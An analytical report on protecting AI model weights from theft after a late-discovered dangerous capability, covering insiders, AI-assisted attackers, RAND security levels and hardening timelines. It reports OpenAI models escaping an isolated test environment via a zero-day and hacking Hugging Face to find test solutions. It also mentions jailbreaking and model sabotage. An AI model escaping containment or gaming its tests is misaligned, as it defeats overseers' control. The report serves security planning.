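When a developer discovers a dangerous capability late, it has already been treating the model as ordinary for months. If a model that has existed since January is found to be dangerous in May, for example, there might be checkpoints from the last weeks of training, a backup in another building, a thousand serving copies, a cloud partner's copies and a dozen fine-tuned versions on research machines. A late checkpoint or a fine-tuned version may be nearly as dangerous as the finished model. The developer made all of these copies, and decided who could access them, under its rules for a harmless model.

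Some copies of the weights may not be on any list. RAND warns of forgotten checkpoints and supposedly temporary copies, and of copies that a team made deliberately without telling security staff. Other industries have had trouble with extra copies, both known and unknown. Attackers got into backups of Uber's user databases, which it kept in a less secure environment not used for live service. A thief who stole a laptop from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee also got records on 17.5 million people.

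The theft rate r depends on every copy of the weights. If the main copy contributes 0.02 thefts a year, 20 others contribute 0.004 each, and these risks are independent, r is 0.10. Making the main copy perfectly safe would then lower the chance of theft over a year only from 9.5% to 7.7%. The developer therefore has to find all the copies first, and RAND treats gathering them into a few monitored places as a precondition for many other controls.

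A developer that discovers a dangerous capability late may be unable to tell whether someone has already stolen the weights. Logs kept for an ordinary model may not record every time someone read the weight file, and the developer cannot collect the missing records afterward.

### AI help for attackers

RAND compiled its estimates in 2024, and AI has since changed what a small group can do. Anthropic reports on attackers it caught using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there.

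Those were criminals looking for whatever they could find. Anthropic also describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, but Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now outpace defenders, "at least in theory".

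The report does not show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own models. Except in one case of distillation, the attackers managed with ordinary models rather than the company's most capable ones.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is more direct evidence of how fast AI models can hack. OpenAI was testing several of its models on hacking tasks when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. The breach took hours, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Its unnamed sources said a talented human would typically need a couple of weeks. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but a thief could direct similar models at a chosen target.

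The breach was partly foreseeable. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and hacking tests had already pointed to this level of skill. Matt Suiche, an engineer at an AI security company, told Reuters that his firm's agents got similar results without the latest models, according to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* in The Straits Times. His firm sells such agents, so he has an interest in saying so.

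How the models escaped their test environment is as relevant to weight theft as how they broke into their target. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* reports that they reached the open internet by finding and using a zero-day, although OpenAI had called the environment highly isolated. A thief who has reached a copy of the weights inside a research network needs the same kind of exit. However, the escape doesn't show that terabytes of weights could have left by that path unnoticed.

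If AI lets one person do the work of ten, some OC2 attackers move up towards OC3, and a developer with SL2 security is less safe than when it chose that level. The effect is probably strongest for attacks carried out through software, such as searching for flaws, deceiving staff, collecting exposed credentials and finding forgotten copies. AI helps much less with bugging an office, tampering with hardware or storming a building. It may therefore narrow the gap between criminals and states' routine operations more than the gap between criminals and states' top-priority operations.

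Defenders can use the same tools, and a developer can search its own code for flaws before an attacker sees it, but the tools have not always helped. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help investigate the breach, their safety guardrails blocked the requests, so the company used a Chinese model instead. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. Fixing a flaw can take much longer than finding it, and criminals use AI to attack systems whose owners have not yet installed a published patch.

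In the months after a late discovery, the attacker probably has the advantage. AI can speed up software repairs, but it can't do much to help replace hardware, rebuild data centres or vet staff, and the thief needs to succeed only once. If AI doubled the theft rate from 0.10 to 0.20 a year halfway through a one-year window, the chance of theft over the year would rise from 9.5% to 13.9%. With several years to prepare, a developer might gain the advantage by removing most of the security flaws before it trained the model.

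### The record of outside thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weight theft up to December 2025, and the Hugging Face breach does not appear to have changed that. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The criminals in Anthropic's report stole companies' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, but a key's owner can cancel it.

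The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Extortionists threaten to publish what they have taken, and a criminal who posted the weights online would reveal the theft at once. A state has good reason to keep a theft secret. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The victim may not know either, since most such attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

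Whatever one's starting estimate, the absence of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence against theft by a group whose successes rarely become public. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that, before looking at the record, someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading closed model at 20%, and thinks that one such theft in ten would become public. Finding no publicly known theft should lower the estimate only to about 18%. If the starting estimate for extortionists is also 20%, but four in five of their thefts would become public, the same finding should lower the estimate to about 5%.

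## Insiders and infiltration by hostile groups

Insiders are employees, contractors or partners' staff who misuse their legitimate access to a developer's systems, or are forced to misuse it. Unlike outside thieves, they don't have to break in before looking for the weights. When dangerous capabilities are discovered late, many people may already have such access, because the developer granted it under its ordinary rules.

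### Kinds of insider

An ideological insider acts from conviction, such as support for a violent cause, loyalty to a foreign government, or a belief that powerful AI should belong to everybody. Such a person may have no debts or grievances and may be a very good employee.

A paid or coerced insider acts for someone else. When Anthropic planned its ASL-3 security in 2025, the physical attacks it considered included office break-ins and the coercion of employees. A coerced employee is a victim as well as a security risk, and might report the threat if doing so seemed safe.

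Infiltration means placing or recruiting an insider on behalf of a hostile group or state. A planted employee takes the job to steal the weights and may have an invented background that looks better than a real one. A careless insider means no harm but may leave an access key in a shared file or give a friend a copy of the weights.

Staff of cloud companies, testing organisations and contractors can fall into any of these groups, but the developer did not hire them and cannot dismiss them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at AI companies, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began, which is less serious than stealing the weights.

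### What insiders have taken

Both leaks of weights that RAND counts seem to have started with people who had permission to hold a copy. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, anyone could download the weights from a file-sharing network. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta in a letter that June, but the weights could no longer be recalled. Nobody has publicly established who posted them.

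In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a file's source. Watermarks can help a developer find a leaker, which may deter others from leaking.

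Neither company treated these models as dangerous, so the leaks are weak evidence of how staff would behave around weights they knew to be dangerous, but better evidence of how staff behave around weights the developer still believes are ordinary.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to his indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year before Google noticed. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department.

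Ding's method would not work for terabytes of weights, but other parts of the case would apply to weight theft. The indictment says that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, so the entry records showed him at work in America. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing before he resigned. Google learned only after he resigned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Nobody had put these facts together, although each was available to someone.

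North Korea has planted employees on a much larger scale. Its government sends technology workers to take remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, mostly to earn wages for the state. Christina Chapman, an American, kept the workers' company laptops running in her Arizona home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. She was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The Justice Department said her scheme had placed workers at 309 American companies using 68 stolen identities. It said that in another case, a worker's overseas accomplice had taken export-controlled files from a California defence contractor that builds AI-powered equipment. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers copied their employers' code and demanded money not to release it.

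There is no public case of a worker placed by a state reaching a frontier model's weights. Still, a state that can fill hundreds of ordinary programming jobs has a good chance of getting someone hired at an AI developer or one of its suppliers. That person would then need a job close to the weights, which is harder to get remotely.

### Why a terrorist group might want someone inside

Terrorist groups usually lack hackers who can find an unknown software flaw and work their way through a well-defended network. But some groups are good at recruiting, and a believer in the cause who already has a suitable job saves the group most of the technical work. The group can wait until it trusts the person before revealing what it wants.

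A sympathiser among the staff who test versions without guardrails could help a hostile group without taking the weights. They could ask the model a few questions and pass on the answers, which might be enough to revive a stalled project.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented hostile group with scientific ambitions. It recruited graduates of leading universities, including Seiichi Endo, who had studied biology at Kyoto University, and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Five years later, the police discovered that companies run by its members had been writing software for government agencies. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told a US House committee in May 2000 that the cult had developed a system for tracking 150 police vehicles, including unmarked cars, and had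 received secret data on 115 of them. It had written software for at least 80 companies and 10 government agencies, often as a subcontractor, so the customers had almost no way of knowing who was doing the work.

Those contracts probably served mainly to raise money, and the police announced no sabotage. But the contracts let members of a group that had committed mass murder into the software supply chain of the police investigating it, without having to pass an interview at the agency that used the software.

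Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had a contact inside British Airways, a computer specialist named Rajib Karim. He corresponded with the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, who asked whether he could help get a bomb onto a flight to the United States. In 2011, a London court sentenced Karim to 30 years in prison. He was already committed to the cause when he joined the airline, and he was useful to al-Awlaki because he held a legitimate job there.

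After a theft, a terrorist group with rich members could probably afford to run the model. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the ten chips in the earlier example would cost $720 a day. The group would also need someone able to set the model up, and would then have to do the dangerous work itself. Aum had money, laboratories and trained biologists, and still failed with anthrax. In 1993 its members sprayed a liquid containing the bacterium from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had used a strain meant for vaccines, and nobody died. They might have learned of the mistake from a capable model, but they would still have had to obtain a better strain and avoid the police.

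Hostile groups also have easier options than stealing weights. They can use an openly released model, or try to jailbreak a public one by writing prompts that get around its safeguards. As developers make jailbreaking harder, using an insider to steal the weights becomes relatively more attractive. This is a reason to strengthen protection against theft along with the safeguards, even for a developer that thinks misuse by customers is the larger risk.

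There is no public record of a terrorist group placing or recruiting anyone at a frontier developer. The argument that one might try rests on cases from other industries and on what would be convenient for such a group. An attempt that failed early might look like a rejected application or an unexplained resignation, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, though it doesn't suggest that anyone has. The leaks of 2023 and 2024, commercial theft and infiltration by states are better-supported reasons for a developer to plan for insiders, and most of the same defences would also work against a terrorist.

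### Personnel defences and how fast they work

The times in this table are rough judgements for a company that already manages its computers and accounts centrally.

| Defence | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing access that a job does not need | Days for obvious cases, weeks for the rest | Can stop legitimate research |
| Approval by a second person | Weeks, longer if staff tools have to change | The second person may not look closely |
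| Logging every use of the weights | Days to weeks | Does not cover the past |
| Monitoring behaviour | Months, to learn what is normal | Many false alarms |
| Exit procedures | Hours | The leaver may already have a copy |
| Vetting | Months | A clean record may be false, or may not last |

Role-based limits give staff only the access their work requires. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for several levels of clearance, separate permissions for each role, and research tools that let staff work on a model without touching its weights directly. Such tools make the limits easier to work under, because a researcher who can run an experiment through a controlled interface has little reason to ask for the weights. The developer has to build that interface before the limits take effect, or researchers will still need direct access.

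Employees who still need access to the weights can be required to get a second person's approval. Under the system Anthropic reported in May 2025, an employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic had written about this control in July 2023 and still listed it among its planned safeguards in October 2024, although it said many of those safeguards were already in place. A company starting from nothing would probably need more than two weeks to set up such a system.

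Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights can make insider theft much less likely if approvers check the requests. Suppose 200 people can each take the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 2%. If theft instead requires two willing people, and willingness is independent, there are 19,900 possible pairs, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of both being willing. The total chance falls to about 0.02%. But if approvers accept half of all requests without looking, a lone thief can ask for approval, and the chance rises to about 1%. Careless approval by a tired or friendly colleague therefore weakens this defence more than the possibility of a conspiracy does. Having a randomly chosen colleague read all code and commands before they run is safer but very slow.

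Logs help only if someone examines them. Anthropic planned both automatic alerts and manual checks on access to weights, along with decoys that include fake model weights. No employee has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so opening one is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than working at an unusual hour. Behavioural monitoring looks for changes in conduct, such as downloads at night or sudden interest in another team's files. It relies on comparison with normal conduct, so it will be less useful in the weeks after a late discovery, when everyone's conduct will change.

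Exit procedures include cutting off a leaver's accounts, recovering their equipment and reviewing what they copied in recent months. A developer can cut off the accounts within minutes of a resignation. It should do the same when a contractor's project ends, which is easier to overlook.

### Why vetting cannot be rushed

A background check compares what a person claims with what others can confirm. Employers, universities and referees take time to answer, and some are abroad. In recent years the US government has needed around eight months for a typical top-secret clearance, even though its investigators can interview neighbours and search government files. A private company lacks the same authority to do either, and US law bars most private employers from giving lie detector tests.

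Planted employees are best prepared for quick checks. In July 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer. The applicant had passed four video interviews, and a background check found no problems because he had used a real person's stolen identity. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the new employee's laptop started loading malware. It had given new staff only limited access, and it said the worker had taken no data.

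After a late discovery, a developer that wants to vet 200 people with access must either suspend their access until the checks finish or leave it in place. Suspending it may stop the engineers who are trying to secure the model. If access stays in place, vetting gives no protection for the first few months. Hardening adds to the problem because it requires new security staff and contractors who need deep access quickly. A hostile group that has heard about the problem, perhaps from the developer's own announcement, will know to seek these jobs for its members.

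Shortening the access list is much faster. Cutting it from 200 people to 20 would reduce the 2% in the earlier example to 0.2%, and the developer doesn't have to decide who is trustworthy. Vetting can then begin with the remaining 20. The reduction is smaller if the other 180 can still get a copy by asking one of the 20 for a favour, so the developer needs the approval rule as well.

### What suspicion costs

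Monitoring mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, one of whom plans a theft, and a system that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 20 innocent people, and any one flagged person will have about a 4% chance of being the thief. Those odds are acceptable if an investigator only reviews the logs quietly, but suspending everyone flagged would punish about 20 loyal employees to find one thief, and their friends would know about it.

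The burden of insider screening tends to fall on foreign staff. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 people who had taken their first degree in China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those who had taken theirs in America. A developer that treated them all as suspects would damage its research, and US law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin. It would also miss people who leak weights without a foreign government's involvement, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu.

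From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The department ended the campaign after acknowledging that it had added to a perception of bias against people with ties to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 American academics of Chinese descent and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers. The respondents were academics rather than company staff, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, but the figure is high enough to worry an employer that depends on researchers of Chinese descent.

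Employees also withhold information from the security team out of fear. An employee whose parents have been visited by foreign intelligence officers needs to report it, but will probably stay quiet, as the officers want, if reporting means losing a job and perhaps a visa. In 2024, Anthropic planned to set up an insider threat programme with incentives to report risks. Promising paid leave, legal help and a way back to work would encourage reporting more than further training would.

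Secrecy inside a company has a similar drawback. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the full text of the company's risk reports. Other staff with regular clearance, who used to receive the full text, now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some material was sensitive enough to need tighter limits on access as the company grew. The change is a reasonable protection against insiders, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake in the full report. Under the same policy, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

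### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against basic insiders, who don't have persistent access and can't request temporary access.

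"Sophisticated" therefore refers to a person's access, not their skill. A mediocre programmer with the right permissions would be a sophisticated insider, even though a brilliant one in the sales department would be a basic insider. As it now stood, the standard did not guarantee protection against the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic argued that these thefts contribute little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the total risk. For automated AI research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require a theft.

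The first argument is sound if the thief keeps the weights private, but weaker if the thief posts them online, as happened with LLaMA, because a single theft then gives everyone a model without safeguards. The second argument does not cover a rival that steals a model to speed up its own research and takes less care than Anthropic would, although Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would stop a state that targeted it specifically.

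Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, also objected that criminals often take over an employee's account. The standard still promised to withstand organised gangs, but a company that cannot withstand its own engineers may also be unable to withstand a gang using an engineer's password. Requiring approval from two people partly addresses this, since one stolen account should not be enough. The exclusion left that control in place, but Anthropic no longer claimed that its controls were sufficient against the people excluded.

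The timing of the change drew as much criticism as its content. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Some critics suspected that the company had weakened the standard because it could not meet the old one. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and published both the change and its reasons. Public information does not show whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability late will face the same temptation, because redefining adequate security lets it declare the exposure window closed in a day without improving security.

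Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. For future capability levels, the policy no longer lists required controls, which Anthropic came to consider too rigid. Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its risks and which attackers the argument should address. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

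### The dispute over cloud partners' staff

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the ASL-3 standard had a larger gap. Anthropic had promised that ASL-3 would protect against corporate espionage teams. But its models run in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build their own AI models. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have practically unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights, and could alter the entry records and read the weights out of memory. Anthropic would then be failing to meet its commitment.

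Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change answered the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. At this level he was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough.

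Much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "insider". Habryka said that he and nearly everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that if it also included anyone at a partner with access to the machines, the group excluded from the standard would grow from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. At the earlier rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and if each person could act alone, the chance of a theft in a year would be about 0.75% with 75 people and 22% with 2,500. Karnofsky rejected the larger figure. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom he believed worked at Anthropic, and he was unsure why the policy referred to access to systems. He read the standard as still covering partner employees who could only reach the machines, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against them.

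Amazon says its Nitro system gives no employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka pointed to a long history of successful attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, which he took as a sign that they did not yet meet that standard. A technician acting alone would probably fail against a system like Nitro. A team with the data centre owner's backing would have much better odds, but it would need a motive strong enough to risk prison and the loss of every other customer's trust.

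Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. He mainly objected that the policy promised more than the company delivered. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, access approval and audit logs. However, partners run these controls themselves, which is a problem for a developer that has just discovered a dangerous capability. The developer can close its own engineer's account in minutes, but it has to ask a cloud company to identify which employees can access the machines and to limit access to fewer people.

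## How long it takes to harden security

Hardening security enough to keep out an organised gang takes months, and keeping out a state takes years. Closing accounts and shortening access lists will not keep out either, so the exposure window lasts until the hardening is finished.

### Six to 12 months for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out a framework for reaching SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates. RAND designed the framework so that a developer could introduce it step by step within six to 12 months. It contains 262 controls, which are individual protective measures such as a rule or a software setting. RAND adapted them from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that high-security organisations commonly use. The controls address 31 routes of attack that RAND rates as highly feasible.

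That works out at about five controls a week over a year, or ten a week over six months. A frontier developer would already have some of them, and many of the rest are probably changes to software and settings, which don't require construction or new chips. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten such controls, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. They include a cap on how fast data can leave the company's systems, a block on unapproved programs, and a requirement that holders of powerful cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how complete the protections are.

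RAND's range is a planning estimate, and Anthropic's record suggests that the upper end is more realistic. Anthropic took almost two years to go from describing two-person approval to reporting it in use. A company that had just found a dangerous capability would presumably move faster. But even with extra resources, broad improvements can take more than a year. In May 2026, Anthropic was already putting extra resources into hardening its internal systems, a goal listed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "Leveling up across the board". It aims to complete a "strong majority" of the planned improvements by July 2027, about 14 months later.

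Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. According to rud.is, Anthropic ran its models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions for all of the roughly 50,000 outside workers who give feedback on the models' answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. Those filters guard against misuse, but a control on access to the weights could fail in the same way. Hardening security therefore requires time to test controls as well as install them.

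### Years for SL5

An SL5 system would have to withstand a thousand specialists with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of what that would take in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025 and wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse everything in it. MATS, a research training programme, says the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

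The draft starts with buildings, hardware and workforce because developers have to plan them years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". A later web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls, compared with RAND's 262 for a lower security level. It keeps the controls that take a long time to put in place and leaves out the many ordinary ones that SL5 would also need.

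The design puts one network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet, and researchers do most of their work there. The inner network, called a "weight enclave", holds the weights and runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection makes it too slow to carry the weights away, even if every other defence fails. The rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding against stray radio signals, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in.

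### Which steps set the pace

Thiergart and colleagues divide the work into five streams. They give few durations, so the last column of this table is partly a judgement.

| Stream | What the developer needs | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Sealed, shielded rooms with controlled entrances | Choosing a site, construction, inspection |
| Chips | Processors that protect weights even from the computer they are plugged into | Chip makers' design cycles, which take years |
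| Staff | Thoroughly vetted custodians | Background checks and the legal limits on them |
| Network | An isolated network, with encryption devices from two different suppliers | Secure rooms at both ends of every link |
| Suppliers | Inspected parts and screened training data | Checking each supplier, and unsolved research problems |

A developer can start all five at once, so the slowest one determines when the work is finished. Suppose that suitable chips take 36 months, a building 24, vetting eight and new software six (all invented figures). These four would take 74 months one after another, but 36 in parallel. Halving the software work would then save no time, and neither would finishing the building a year early. But some steps have to wait, because nobody can install the chips before the rooms exist or test the whole system before the chips are in. If installation and testing take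 another three months, the total is 39.

Developers have less control over chips than over any other step. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor to keep their memory separate, and that commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. A developer that wants stronger protection has to tell the chip maker while the chip is still being designed. It may be able to fix some weaknesses without the chip maker's help. For example, an attacker could combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. The developer could prevent this by running only a small set of programs that it has verified can't leak data this way, though that makes the engineering harder.

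Vetting staff can delay the use of a building that is already finished. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five clearances may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, which requires at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, even without allowing for holidays. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet anyone well enough for SL5 without government help.

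Two other estimates are also in years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and security operations, with the White House coordinating agencies over the next two to three years. On AI Lab Watch, a blog about developers' safety practices, the author writes that finishing in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, but says this is only an impression from talking to security people.

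The SL5 Task Force wants developers to do the slow preparation early, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to work under SL5 rules all the time from now on. AI Lab Watch adds that AI will probably speed up some security work, especially in software, before anyone needs SL5, so developers should begin with the work that AI can't speed up much. That seems to include construction, chip orders and vetting.

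### Where developers stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are probably close to SL3 and some way short of the security needed to stop a state. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments put both companies at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

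Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' protections, gave a similar assessment on the record. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

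If a developer at SL3 discovers a dangerous capability late, the model's weights are already protected from most criminals. A developer just below SL3 could still need months of work to reach that point, depending on which controls are missing.

Anthropic had conceded part of this in August. Its risk report did not count sophisticated insiders, or states that use new chains of zero-days, among the attackers its protections should stop. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop these attackers. Its admission about its own security is credible, since it brings Anthropic no obvious benefit. Its statement about rivals is weaker evidence, because companies keep the details of their security secret. AI Lab Watch points out that a developer can't prove its security level to outsiders even when it wants to.

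In the same report, Anthropic gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. Its models run on a growing number of machines, at providers whose security varies. AI is improving faster than defences are. And as developers make it harder to misuse or distill models through legitimate accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. If a developer takes a year to reach SL3, criminals may therefore have become more capable by then.

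Having more models to protect also adds to the work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described Model 2, its most capable model at the time, as one of "many different exploratory versions" that it trains without intending to release. Each version has weights that need protection. thezvi thinks a theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and objects that Anthropic protects it only to the ASL-3 standard.

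### The risk while the work goes on

Suppose that a developer discovers a dangerous capability in December 2026 and that the invented theft rate of 0.10 a year applies until its hardening programme ends. The formula 1 − e^(−rE) then gives these chances of theft:

| Programme | Ends | Chance of theft before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 in nine months | September 2027 | 7.2% |
| SL5 in three years | December 2029 | 25.9% |
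| SL5 in six months, after years of preparation | June 2027 | 4.9% |

These figures leave out the months before the discovery, when the weights already existed. The first two rows also aren't interchangeable, since SL3 stops fewer thieves. Suppose the rate splits into 0.06 thefts a year by criminals and others whom SL3 would stop, and 0.04 by states. If the developer starts both programmes at once, the first group remains a threat for nine months and states remain one for three years. The expected number of thefts is then 0.06 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 3, or 0.165, which gives a 15.2% chance of theft over the three years.

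Without the SL3 programme, the chance of theft over three years would be 25.9%, so the programme removes a good part of the risk. States account for nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk. Finishing the SL5 programme a year sooner would reduce the chance of theft to 11.8%. Introducing the most effective SL3 controls first can also help. If the criminals' rate fell steadily to zero over the nine months, instead of staying at 0.06 until the end, the chance would be 13.3%.

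The three-year programme may also finish too late to help the model that prompted it. If openly downloadable models gained the dangerous capability within the estimated 6 to 12 months, anyone could download a similar model long before December 2029, and the developer's old weights would no longer be worth spending a billion dollars to steal. SL5 work that starts after a discovery therefore mostly protects later models. Protecting the original model depends on how quickly the developer can reach SL3 and what it does in the meantime.

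### What strong security costs in research speed

Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main drawback of tighter security is slower research. Spending on guards and equipment is probably a smaller burden. If fewer employees can reach the weights, some staff will find it harder to contribute, and if teams keep their methods from each other, fewer people can spot a mistake. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks no company could accept a measure that slowed its research by, say, 50% when its closest competitor is only months behind. Researchers might also leave for a company with fewer rules. Requiring government clearances for everyone would exclude the many foreign citizens American developers depend on.

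The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would slow research. It forbids interactive coding inside the enclave, so a researcher who wants to change one line of a program there has to submit the change for testing and signing. It lets researchers try unreviewed code in the outer network, under confinement, which should preserve some of the speed. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because each enclave has to fit inside one facility and anything too large for its outgoing connection must travel between sites on encrypted drives.

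In April 2026 Anthropic began two long-term projects that it calls "moonshot R&D". One is a trial version of a highly secure research environment, part of its effort to measure the burden of such security. The company postponed the end of the first phase from May to September to put more effort into its general hardening. It wrote at the time that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which was when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

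By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and run real workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", and it has begun introducing the controls that the prototypes showed it would need. This is more progress than its doubts in May suggested. But the public roadmap has no figure for the lost productivity, and Anthropic says it did not focus on matching physical security, which includes the construction work that is hardest to speed up.

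The second project checks that a model's answers come from the intended weights. This mainly protects against tampering, so it is less relevant to theft. Anthropic is running a prototype on live traffic, and related checks have caught one harmless fault.

Going by the dates in its roadmap, Anthropic's models could gain dangerous capabilities before it finishes general hardening. The company considers it plausible that by early 2027 its models could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its target for general hardening is July 2027. It added goals for the physical security of data centres only in October 2026, as it prepared to run more of its own.

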